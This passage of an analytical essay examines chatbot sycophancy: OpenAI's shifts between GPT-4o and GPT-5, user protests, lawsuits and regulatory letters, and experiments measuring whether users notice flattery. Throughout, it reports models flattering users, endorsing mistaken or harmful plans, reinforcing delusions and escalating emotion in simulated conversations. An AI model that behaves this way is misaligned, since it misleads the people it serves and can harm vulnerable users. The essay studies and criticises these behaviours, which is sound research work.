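The evaluators' reasons varied. One, frustrated by a lack of success in dating, received the reply "you're worthy of love, just as you are" from GPT-4o, but preferred GPT-5's suggestion to ask trusted friends for feedback. Another said GPT-5 had met a "need for logic" but not a "desire for connection", and felt that GPT-4o was like a friend. Evaluators also had complaints unrelated to candour. They found that both models often sounded robotic, GPT-5 more so, and that GPT-5 kept ending its replies with the same formula about what it could do next.

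The blind test excluded most of the grievances that Lai and Wu describe, because the evaluators did not know when they were reading GPT-4o and had not lost access to it. GPT-4o's advantage almost disappeared under those conditions. This is evidence against the idea that most users were desperate to have the flattery back, and it suggests that much of the protest's strength came from lost relationships, lost routines and the way OpenAI had handled the change.

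But GPT-5 did not win either. If users reward candour, a model with less than a quarter as many sycophancy problems should have had some advantage, unless its other faults offset it. The 9% also includes only the sycophancy that evaluators noticed. If they sometimes mistook GPT-4o's validation for insight, they would have counted it in the model's favour.

Surge AI used the API versions of OpenAI's models, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved considerably worse through the API than in ChatGPT. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how sycophantic GPT-4o was for ordinary ChatGPT users.

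### The pressure to be warmer

On 15 August, eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI also announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. According to the announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), users would notice touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", but these were "not flattery". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the first version of GPT-5.

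Even if the model says "Good question" to everyone, that harms the breakfast seller much less than a missing calculation. Still, some customers disliked the phrase, so OpenAI was now receiving complaints from both sides. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies.

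In October, Altman promised a larger change. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said that because the company had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", it would within weeks offer a version with a personality that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", according to the post's text in NDTV. Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues*, pointed out that OpenAI had announced a 120-day plan for new protections only a little over a month earlier.

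That same month, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

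That target looks modest. The number of weekly users had grown by about 9% a month between April and October, so if daily use had kept pace, OpenAI would have reached the target within three weeks. Either growth had slowed sharply by October, or the 5% was meant to be in addition to growth the company already expected. It is unclear from the newspaper's account which is true.

If competition reliably rewarded candour, a less sycophantic ChatGPT should have put pressure on its rivals to follow. The memo describes pressure in the opposite direction. But it is an internal judgement, not a measurement, and "connecting" could refer to GPT-5's formality, caution or habit of offering lists as much as to a lack of validation. Rivals may also have been gaining ground for reasons unrelated to tone. The memo does show that the manager responsible for ChatGPT saw the safer model's manner as a commercial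 problem.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November with a more conversational tone and said the changes made ChatGPT "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

### Letting users choose the warmth

OpenAI had promised in April to let people choose among several personalities, and Altman called customisation the "real solution" when he announced the warmer GPT-5. The first four presets, released with GPT-5, were Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. GPT-5.1 added Professional, Candid and Quirky, which brought the list to eight including the default, and renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient. VentureBeat reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, told users that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs".

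After users complained about the tone of the next model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates to 19 December. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the settings apply to new chats and work alongside the chosen personality, the user's own instructions and what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

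The presets work by changing the instructions that accompany each prompt, according to *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities*. They therefore have the same limits as OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt in April. Friendly should not undo GPT-5's training against sycophancy, and Candid cannot make the model much more candid than it was trained to be. OpenAI said the first four presets met its internal standard for sycophancy, but did not publish that standard.

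In principle, these settings separate warmth from agreement, which GPT-4o had combined. A reply can be as warm as the user likes and still point out that every breakfast loses a dollar. The settings also partly address the complaint about lost choice.

These settings don't help users who cannot tell that something is missing. The seller who chooses Candid might learn that the name is dull and the loyalty card is a cliché, and still not hear about the loss on each order. The blunt tone could make the advice more convincing. Users can adjust how enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds, but not whether it checks the figures, and if they choose a setting by how the replies feel, they are making the same kind of judgment as when they click thumbs-up.

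Personal settings may also make public complaints less effective, because readers who see a screenshot of absurd praise may now assume that the user chose settings that produce it.

OpenAI also kept adjusting the default personality, which most users still rely on. It was evidently still correcting for both too much restraint and too little. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 22 January 2026 announce a GPT-5.2 personality that is "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to the context. On 10 February, OpenAI promised replies that were "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, it reported that it had cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which invite another message.

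### GPT-4o's retirement

Paying users who got GPT-4o back in August did not always get replies from it. In September, OpenAI began sending sensitive or emotional parts of conversations to other models, whichever model the user had picked. Attached users most wanted GPT-4o for those conversations. Turley confirmed the rerouting publicly on 27 September, and Wu records the admission as another trigger for #keep4o posts.

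On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, and users got 15 days. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

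OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users in October, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) applied the same share to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000.

The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could use it. Only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Subscribers also had to choose GPT-4o over the default, knowing that ChatGPT might switch them to another model when the conversation turned personal.

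Even 2% is small, and it suggests that few subscribers wanted GPT-4o enough to keep selecting it. But we can infer little from it about the demand for warmth or validation, because OpenAI had been adding what people liked about GPT-4o to its successors. OpenAI said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users who switched may have lost interest in being flattered, or they may have found enough of what they liked in the new models. A comparison of GPT-4o with the original, less warm GPT-5 after several months would have been more informative, but OpenAI has not published one.

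The company ignored the second protest for understandable commercial reasons. It now had a warmer replacement, and few people were complaining. Some employees had other reasons for wanting GPT-4o gone. In a since-deleted November post that Wu quotes, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon had called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither alignment nor the lawsuits against the company.

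### Whether the law drove the repair

Those lawsuits are a reason to think OpenAI may have made ChatGPT less sycophantic because it feared the courts and regulators, in which case customers deserve little of the credit. Fast Company suggested in August that OpenAI had deliberately reduced GPT-5's emotional intelligence to avoid a direction that was worrying and "legally damaging".

The first wrongful death suit came too late to influence GPT-5's training. OpenAI had already trained the model against sycophancy and measured the result when Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025, 19 days after the release. The threat of litigation could have mattered earlier, since the company had been receiving disturbing messages from users since March. On 30 July, in a brief for Georgetown Law, four former technologists from US enforcement agencies asked what OpenAI had known about sycophancy before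 April, who had approved the update, and whether it had told users afterwards that they had received replies it considered a safety concern. But a brief published a week before the launch could hardly have changed the training, and OpenAI reportedly decided to speed up its sycophancy tests after the April embarrassment.

The order of events after August is more suggestive.

| Date | Legal or official step | OpenAI's change |
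|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | | Releases GPT-5, trained to be less sycophantic |
| 12–15 August | | Restores GPT-4o for all paying users and makes GPT-5 warmer |
| 26 August | Raine family sues | |
| 2 September | | Announces that it will send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models |
| 11 September | Federal Trade Commission opens its inquiry | |
| 3 October | | Trains GPT-5 to respond better to distress |
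| 14 October | | Promises a personality more like GPT-4o's |
| 27 October | | Extends its *Model Spec* to delusions, mania and emotional reliance |
| Early November | Four more wrongful death suits | |
| 12 November | | Releases the warmer GPT-5.1 |
| December | State attorneys general write about sycophantic outputs | Adds warmth and enthusiasm controls |
| 13 February 2026 | | Retires GPT-4o |

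OpenAI announced the change in routing for people in distress a week after the Raine family sued, and Gizmodo links the tighter restrictions to the case. OpenAI later said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. Under the October *Model Spec*, the assistant should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false beliefs, which is a rule against sycophancy where it can do the most damage. The assistant should also avoid language that could isolate users or make them rely on it emotionally. Customer pressure is a poor explanation for these changes, because many of the affected users had not complained and might have resented them.

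Over the same months, OpenAI made ChatGPT's usual tone warmer. Despite legal pressure, it released GPT-5.1 within days of the November suits and the warmth controls in the same month as the letter from the attorneys general. The sequence suggests that the law pushed OpenAI to protect people in crisis, while customers pushed it to make ChatGPT more pleasant for everyone else. Timing alone cannot prove this, because OpenAI was also responding to press reports and its own research, and each change took an unknown time to prepare.

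The official inquiries had broader aims than the suits. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions, particularly for effects on children, and how they make money from users' engagement. The order requested information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In the December letter, dozens of state attorneys general warned OpenAI and other AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might violate state laws, and asked for stronger safeguards. Both steps came after GPT-5's launch, the letter by four months, so neither can have caused the drop in sycophancy that OpenAI measured at the launch.

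Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted five wrongful death claims in late November 2025, none of which the courts had decided. Even undecided cases can influence a company through the cost of defending them, the documents it may have to disclose and the publicity. They can also give it a reason to publish fewer measurements, if it expects them to be cited in court. Kirgis and colleagues note that filings in the Raine case cite GPT-5's system card as evidence of inadequate testing. Outsiders already know little about how OpenAI scores sycophancy.

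Dulleck and Kerschbamer count legal liability among the things that can keep experts honest, and it can apply to failures that customers never notice. After a death, a family can read the transcript and see problems that the person using the chatbot missed. But the harm has to be serious enough to justify a lawsuit, and the family has to show that the replies contributed to it. The breakfast seller who loses $40,000 would probably have a weak case, because the transcript would contain several sensible suggestions, no false statements and a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

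## Experiments on whether users notice and dislike sycophancy (2025 and 2026)

Customers can correct a sycophantic chatbot only if they notice the sycophancy and dislike it. Protests and lawsuits are weak evidence about the many users who never post or sue. Experiments can include these users, giving them chatbots that differ in how readily they agree and asking their opinions of the chatbots.

### Advice about quarrels

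*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) first compared 11 language models with people. The comparison used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which the community had blamed the poster, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned.

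The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, people who took a clear position endorsed the user 39% of the time, so 49% more often would be 58%. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models' rates, which ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, more than twice the human rate.

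The 49 is apparently the average of 48 points for the advice requests, 51 for the Reddit disputes and 47 for the harmful acts. The human rate for the disputes is zero because the researchers chose posts the community had condemned. They report no human rate for the harmful acts, so the 47 is how often the models endorsed them.

For the advice requests and harmful acts, these rates also exclude replies without an explicit verdict. On the advice requests, that leaves out 57% to 86% of AI replies, depending on the model, and 68% of human replies. Counting all replies, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% and people did in 12%, a much smaller gap. Two of the smaller models endorsed users about as rarely as people did.

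GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic, endorsed the user in 39% of all its replies to the advice requests, twice GPT-4o's share. It endorsed only 4% of the harmful acts, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. (The GPT-4o version tested dates from November 2024, well before HH.) Much of the extra endorsement may have been deserved, since many people who ask for advice have sensible plans. Still, a model can improve on OpenAI's tests and agree more often in everyday advice.

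Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to approve or disapprove of the participant's conduct. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving replies. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7, and all the others ran from 1 to 7.

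| Outcome | Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
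| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller, but still present, when people discussed their own lives. Of the participants who received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who received an approving one. A friendly tone did not change how much the replies swayed people's judgement of the dispute.

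The chatbot that these experiments call non-sycophantic sided against the user. In the live chats, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though politely. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict for these chats, so this chatbot must often have been as unfair as the flattering one. They did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compare an adviser who always takes the user's side with one who never does. The effect of flattery would presumably be smaller if it were compared with balanced advice.

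The preference for flattery looks modest. In the live chats, people's wish to use the chatbot again was 13% higher when it approved of their behavior, which implies a rise from about 4.7 to 5.3 out of 7. Quality ratings rose from about 5.1 to 5.6. People gave fairly good ratings even to a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly no matter what they said. A company that releases whichever model scores highest would still choose the flattering one, because even a small advantage is enough if it is reliable.

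Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy. Their results support the claim that flattery earns better ratings. They are weaker evidence that the market won't correct it, because nobody in the experiments paid for a chatbot, chose between two of them or came back a week later.

### Seeing agreement as objectivity

When people in the live chats wrote down their impressions, about 7% of those with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the disapproving one, a difference chance could easily explain. This is limited evidence, because most people did not mention objectivity either way. But those who praised the approving chatbot's fairness had clearly not noticed that it took their side from the start.

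That mistake matters because people who thought their adviser was more objective were also more strongly affected by its approval. In the experiment with labels, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found the effects named in their paper's title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. These effects could make sycophancy harder to notice the longer a conversation lasts, because someone who has grown surer of an opinion has less reason to be suspicious of a chatbot that shares it.

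Telling people that a chatbot is sycophantic changes what they think of it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts. A control group saw no banner, while the others saw one throughout that disclosed only that they were talking to an AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or gave that warning and described the effect sycophancy could have. The more explicit warnings cancelled out the extra trust, the impression of objectivity and the greater wish to return that sycophancy otherwise produced, but the chatbot still swayed people who had read them.

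This is partly encouraging for market correction, because it suggests that many people value sycophantic advice because they mistake it for something better, and would be less loyal to the product if they knew it was sycophantic. A journalist or a rival company could tell them. The chatbot's maker has little reason to, since the banner makes people less keen to come back. The warning also would not have protected the breakfast seller, who might have thought less of ChatGPT and still resigned.

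### Students who used both kinds of chatbot

People who have used only one chatbot may not notice its sycophancy because they have nothing to compare it with. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates a comparison by having each of them use a sycophantic chatbot and a more candid one in turn.

The students, who knew the basics of machine learning, had to fix two programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four faults in each. Before using a chatbot, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to start from those guesses when they asked for help. A hidden second model with access to the solutions identified each student's mistaken beliefs for the chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed those beliefs, while the candid version corrected them,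 though it too might first call a guess a great idea.

With the candid chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely among students. They asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally often, so the main difference was the advice they got.

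In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and only seven described anything like sycophancy. The other five mentioned something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. The students' ratings of the chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment also did not differ significantly.

The students did think that their program had improved more with the candid chatbot and that the candid chatbot had given them more alternative ideas. But most of them did not trace the difference to the sycophantic chatbot's habit of agreeing. One student blamed a poor result on having asked uninformed questions. Another thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it for any. These students attributed bad results to themselves, but market correction requires customers to attribute them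 to the product.

With so few participants, the share who missed the sycophancy is uncertain. If 17 of 24 missed it, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The study was also too small to detect slight differences in the ratings. The performance gap is probably larger than ordinary users would see, because the sycophantic version was instructed to validate mistakes and the candid version had information about the answers that a real competing model would lack.

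The students spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and some recalled differences once the interviewer pressed them. They also used the two chatbots on different programs. A customer can ask both chatbots the same question and compare the answers, which makes a contradiction much easier to see, but few people do this unless they already have doubts. Students who often used chatbots were less misled by the sycophantic one but were no more likely to notice its sycophancy.

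### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, instead of laboratory participants, who know they are being studied. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could weaken someone's hold on their own beliefs, values or decisions.

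In some of these conversations, Claude emphatically validated users' stories of persecution or belief in their own greatness. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were considerably more common in conversations about relationships or how to live. They also became more common over the study period.

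Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. These ratings are the closest available evidence to what OpenAI had when it trained HH, because they came from real customers judging advice about their own lives. They suggest that a company that rewards approval would see some of the most harmful replies as successes.

The link may have other causes. People who share a personal problem may be more likely to thank a chatbot, whatever it replies, than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet. Sycophancy is also only one of the patterns that count as disempowering. A user may be grateful when a chatbot writes a good message to their estranged brother, even if it never flattered them.

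People who approve at the time may also regret it later. Someone who sends a scripted message to a partner learns within hours or days how the partner took it, while the breakfast seller will need months to find out how things went. A company would have to ask the same people again after they had seen the results to learn whether they dislike what happened.

### When agreement lowers trust

Other experiments show that people can be put off by a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Each chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then took the participant's side, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot offered warm praise and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants rated the chatbot's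 authenticity on a seven-point scale.

| | Takes the user's side | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm praise** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral tone** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the praising chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic. Trust followed the same pattern, to the extent that trust depended on authenticity. Of the people whose chatbot praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism in their comments, which is nearly half if the four groups were of equal size. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone explained its agreement by saying, "I think I was making good points."

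His remark describes how a user experiences subtle sycophancy. He noticed that the chatbot agreed with him and took this as a judgement on his argument. In April 2025, HH had combined praise with agreement, which people in this experiment found least authentic. That fits Goedecke's argument that users were objecting to flattery done badly. It also suggests a risk in OpenAI's repairs, because users may trust a chatbot more if a company removes the compliments but leaves the agreement.

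However, the effect is small. The interaction between praise and agreement explains about 2% of the variation in perceived authenticity, and chance alone would produce an interaction at least this large about 3% of the time. Given the published margins of error, neither row of the table would be convincing on its own. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.81.

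Praise separately gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with more trust. Agreement also left people less irritated than balanced responses did. A company that looked only at overall trust might therefore see little reason to remove the praise or the agreement.

Sun and Wang found no overall change in opinions about self-driving cars. Among people who already leaned one way, 73% of those who used a neutral-toned chatbot that agreed with them held or strengthened their position, compared with 57% of those who used a neutral-toned chatbot that gave a balanced view. The average shift was no larger with the agreeing chatbot, so this is at most a hint that inconspicuous agreement is better at entrenching views.

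People seem to react more strongly when the chatbot gets facts wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), María Victoria Carro gave 100 people a task with help from a language model. One group's model went along with false beliefs, and those participants chose to rely on it only 58% of the time. Their trust in it fell, while trust rose in the comparison group. Users can catch a false statement about the world, much as customers catch a defect in an experience good. It is harder for them to check whether a person behaved well in a quarrel or whether a business plan has been properly examined.

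*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared prepared replies to personal problems, written with five degrees of validation. Ratings of trust and competence were highest for replies that were supportive but still analytical, and lower for replies that validated more or less than that.

This helps reconcile Cheng's results with those of Sun and Wang. Cheng's participants in effect chose between full approval and condemnation, so they could prefer approval even if they would have liked another response more. A competitor would offer something near the top of the curve rather than condemnation, and the evidence suggests users would rate it well.

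But a reply at the top of the curve is not necessarily honest. The tactful reply to the breakfast seller is supportive and sounds analytical, with its remarks on the name, the loyalty card and the costs. The seller would probably rate it as highly competent, although it omits the loss on each order.

### How users catch it, and who wants it

Some users notice sycophancy without researchers pointing it out. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments that 54,000 people wrote on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. They read these for recurring themes and, to protect the writers' privacy, paraphrased the examples they published.

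Stock phrases such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of a reply were the easiest sign of sycophancy to spot. Users also ran tests like those of professional evaluators. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up gave it deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others pretended to be somebody else, reworded a question to see whether the answer changed, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini.

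The breakfast seller could have used any of these methods. All of them require the user to suspect something first, and the test with bad ideas also requires knowing which ideas are bad.

Comparing versions from memory is even less reliable. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that ChatGPT became too agreeable only after May, but HH, the version OpenAI rolled back, came out in April.

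Many users who noticed the sycophancy tried to work around it. They wrote standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge them, phrased questions so as not to reveal the answer they hoped for, or asked what they had overlooked. Asking what they had overlooked is probably the best protection for the breakfast seller, because the tactful reply leaves that out. Other users learned to skip the compliments, which makes ChatGPT less irritating but doesn't reduce the agreement in the rest of the reply.

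A few users left. One switched to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after Grok called an offensive joke rude. Others stopped discussing personal matters with any chatbot. These are cases of exit in Hirschman's sense, and they show that some customers will leave over sycophancy, though the study cannot show how many did.

It also describes a user who had been convinced by ChatGPT's praise that a project would succeed. After learning that the praise was indiscriminate, the user lost all motivation, gave up the project and no longer knew what to believe.

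Other users knew that ChatGPT was validating them and were glad of it. They included people dealing with trauma, difficult relationships or low self-esteem, and people with little support from friends or family. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. One mental health practitioner argued that telling someone it took courage to seek help is a legitimate way to support them.

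Some of this is not sycophancy as defined here, because a chatbot can acknowledge a person's distress without misleading them. But one user defended a woman's reliance on ChatGPT during her divorce even though, according to an article about her, it flattered her without ever challenging her. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt how much a chatbot validates users to the situation instead of trying to eliminate validation, and should be more cautious where health or safety is at stake.

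The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, 9% expressed serious concerns, and 8% discussed instructions for reducing it. These figures are rough because they come from counting words, and the 73 search terms used to collect the posts included "letter", "press" and "conversation", so many of the posts may have had nothing to do with flattery. The forum's users are also younger, more Western and more technically minded than the public. Users who mistook ChatGPT's validation for honest judgement would have had no reason to post about it.

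### Months of use and the chance to switch

Nearly all of these results come from single sessions. In April 2025, regular users could compare HH with the version they had used the week before, while most experimental participants used only one chatbot, which was new to them. Experiments may therefore underestimate how many people notice a sudden change. They probably better represent new users and people whose chatbot has always been agreeable.

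Users may tire of flattery, as Piper's comparison with New Coke implies and as OpenAI hoped when it promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction. But flattery may also become a habit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports the effect described in its title. If friends come to seem like hard work by comparison, users could grow more attached to a sycophantic chatbot over the months.

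Bad outcomes also take time to appear. Suppose that each month, 2% of the people who received misleading validation and haven't yet realized the advice was poor find out, and that half of them blame the chatbot. After six months, about 11% would know and fewer than 6% would hold the product responsible. An experiment that ended on the first day would record none of these discoveries. A company would see users leave gradually and could easily attribute the losses to price or to a competitor's new features.

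We also can't infer from ratings what customers will do. People in Cheng's experiments said how likely they were to use the chatbot again, but they were offered no alternative and lost nothing if they were wrong. Real users may stay with a chatbot they distrust because it holds their history or writes good code, or leave one they like because a friend recommends another. To learn whether candour wins customers, researchers would need to give people free access to two equally capable chatbots, one more candid than the other, for several months, and record which one they kept using and how their decisions turned out.

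### Where the results fall

Most of these results fit one of the four cases described earlier.

| | User dislikes it | User does not dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| **User notices** | The sceptics in Sun and Wang's experiment who met praise and agreement together; the participants in *Flattering to Deceive* who stopped relying on the model; Reddit users who worked around ChatGPT's flattery or left | Reddit users who welcomed validation in times of distress |
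| **User does not notice** | Probably most of the 17 students in Bo and colleagues' study; many of the people in the warning-label experiment, judging by how the labels lowered their ratings | Possibly some of Cheng and colleagues' participants and some of the Claude users who approved of disempowering conversations |

The top row is fairly reliable because these users said what they had noticed and how they felt about it. The bottom row involves more guesswork. The students wanted working programs, so they would presumably have objected to a chatbot that confirmed their mistakes, but people in a quarrel have no such clear way to measure what good advice would have achieved.

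The warning-label experiment offers the best evidence that many of the people who fail to notice sycophancy would value it less if they knew about it. But a lower rating from someone who saw a warning banner throughout is not the same as a complaint from someone who has just discovered the sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues came close to testing this. After the live chats, they told every participant that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance and was not a real judgement, but they had already collected the ratings. Asking participants again whether they would reuse the chatbot would have shown how many changed their minds once they knew.

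## How sycophantic chatbots are by late 2026

A chatbot can stop flattering users and still give way when they argue with it, take their side in a quarrel or encourage a delusion. Tim Duffy tested four such tendencies in 2025 and found that a model's result on one did not reliably predict its results on the others. Researchers have since measured several of these tendencies in newer models, and progress has been uneven.

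### Support for delusions

The largest measured improvement concerns delusions. Kirgis and colleagues audited GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in ChatGPT and through the API, which developers use to build models into their own products. They took 14 opening messages from the benchmark SpiralBench. Some raised conspiracy theories, some came from users showing signs of mania or psychosis, and a few were speculative ideas. Kimi K2, an open model, then played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but had instructions not to start it. Each of the 56 conversations lasted 20 turns.

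Two research assistants checked every reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per turn for six of these eight behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API | GPT-5 through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
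| Escalating the drama or emotion | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| Flattery | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 scored 70% lower than GPT-4o for reinforcing delusions and 84% lower for escalation. Kirgis and colleagues also report that it pushed back more on delusions, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

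In open-ended intellectual conversations, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o, though the audit included only a few of these. This may be because such conversations contain fewer warning signs. A user who has slept for two hours and thinks advertisements are answering their thoughts is easier to recognise as unwell than one with a theory about the brain's magnetic fields.

The models also differed in when they suggested outside help. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would have missed a change that one assistant noted in GPT-4o, which calmed a user and recommended professional help for the first five turns, then began escalating rapidly after about the seventh.

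Total harmful behaviour fell by 85% in the API, compared with about 70% in ChatGPT, so testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement. The API results were also unstable. In August 2025, SpiralBench found about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in GPT-5. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October under the same model name, protective behaviour was far more common. OpenAI had changed GPT-5 on 3 October to respond better to distress, which may explain some of the reversal.

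The audit used a simulated user and temporary chats, so it could not measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI has since replaced both models as ChatGPT's default. The results show that the company could greatly reduce its models' support for delusions within months of the April protest, but they do not show how its late-2026 models behave.

### Open flattery

Sycophancy in ChatGPT fell by about half between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the smallest drop among the four harmful behaviours Kirgis and colleagues measured. They describe GPT-5's score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. But the score counts a strong instance three times, so it could mean as little as one strong instance every four turns.

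The two assistants also often disagreed about flattery. Their scores for it had a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.68 for referrals to help. Users who aren't looking for flattery will presumably miss some of it, since even people who are looking for it disagree about where it occurs.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tested newer models and tried to define when praise is excessive. They score how much praise a reply contains and subtract how much the user's contribution deserves. The deserved amount depends on how good the contribution is compared with what one would expect of that user. For example, a five-year-old deserves warm praise for solving a simple sum, but an engineer does not.

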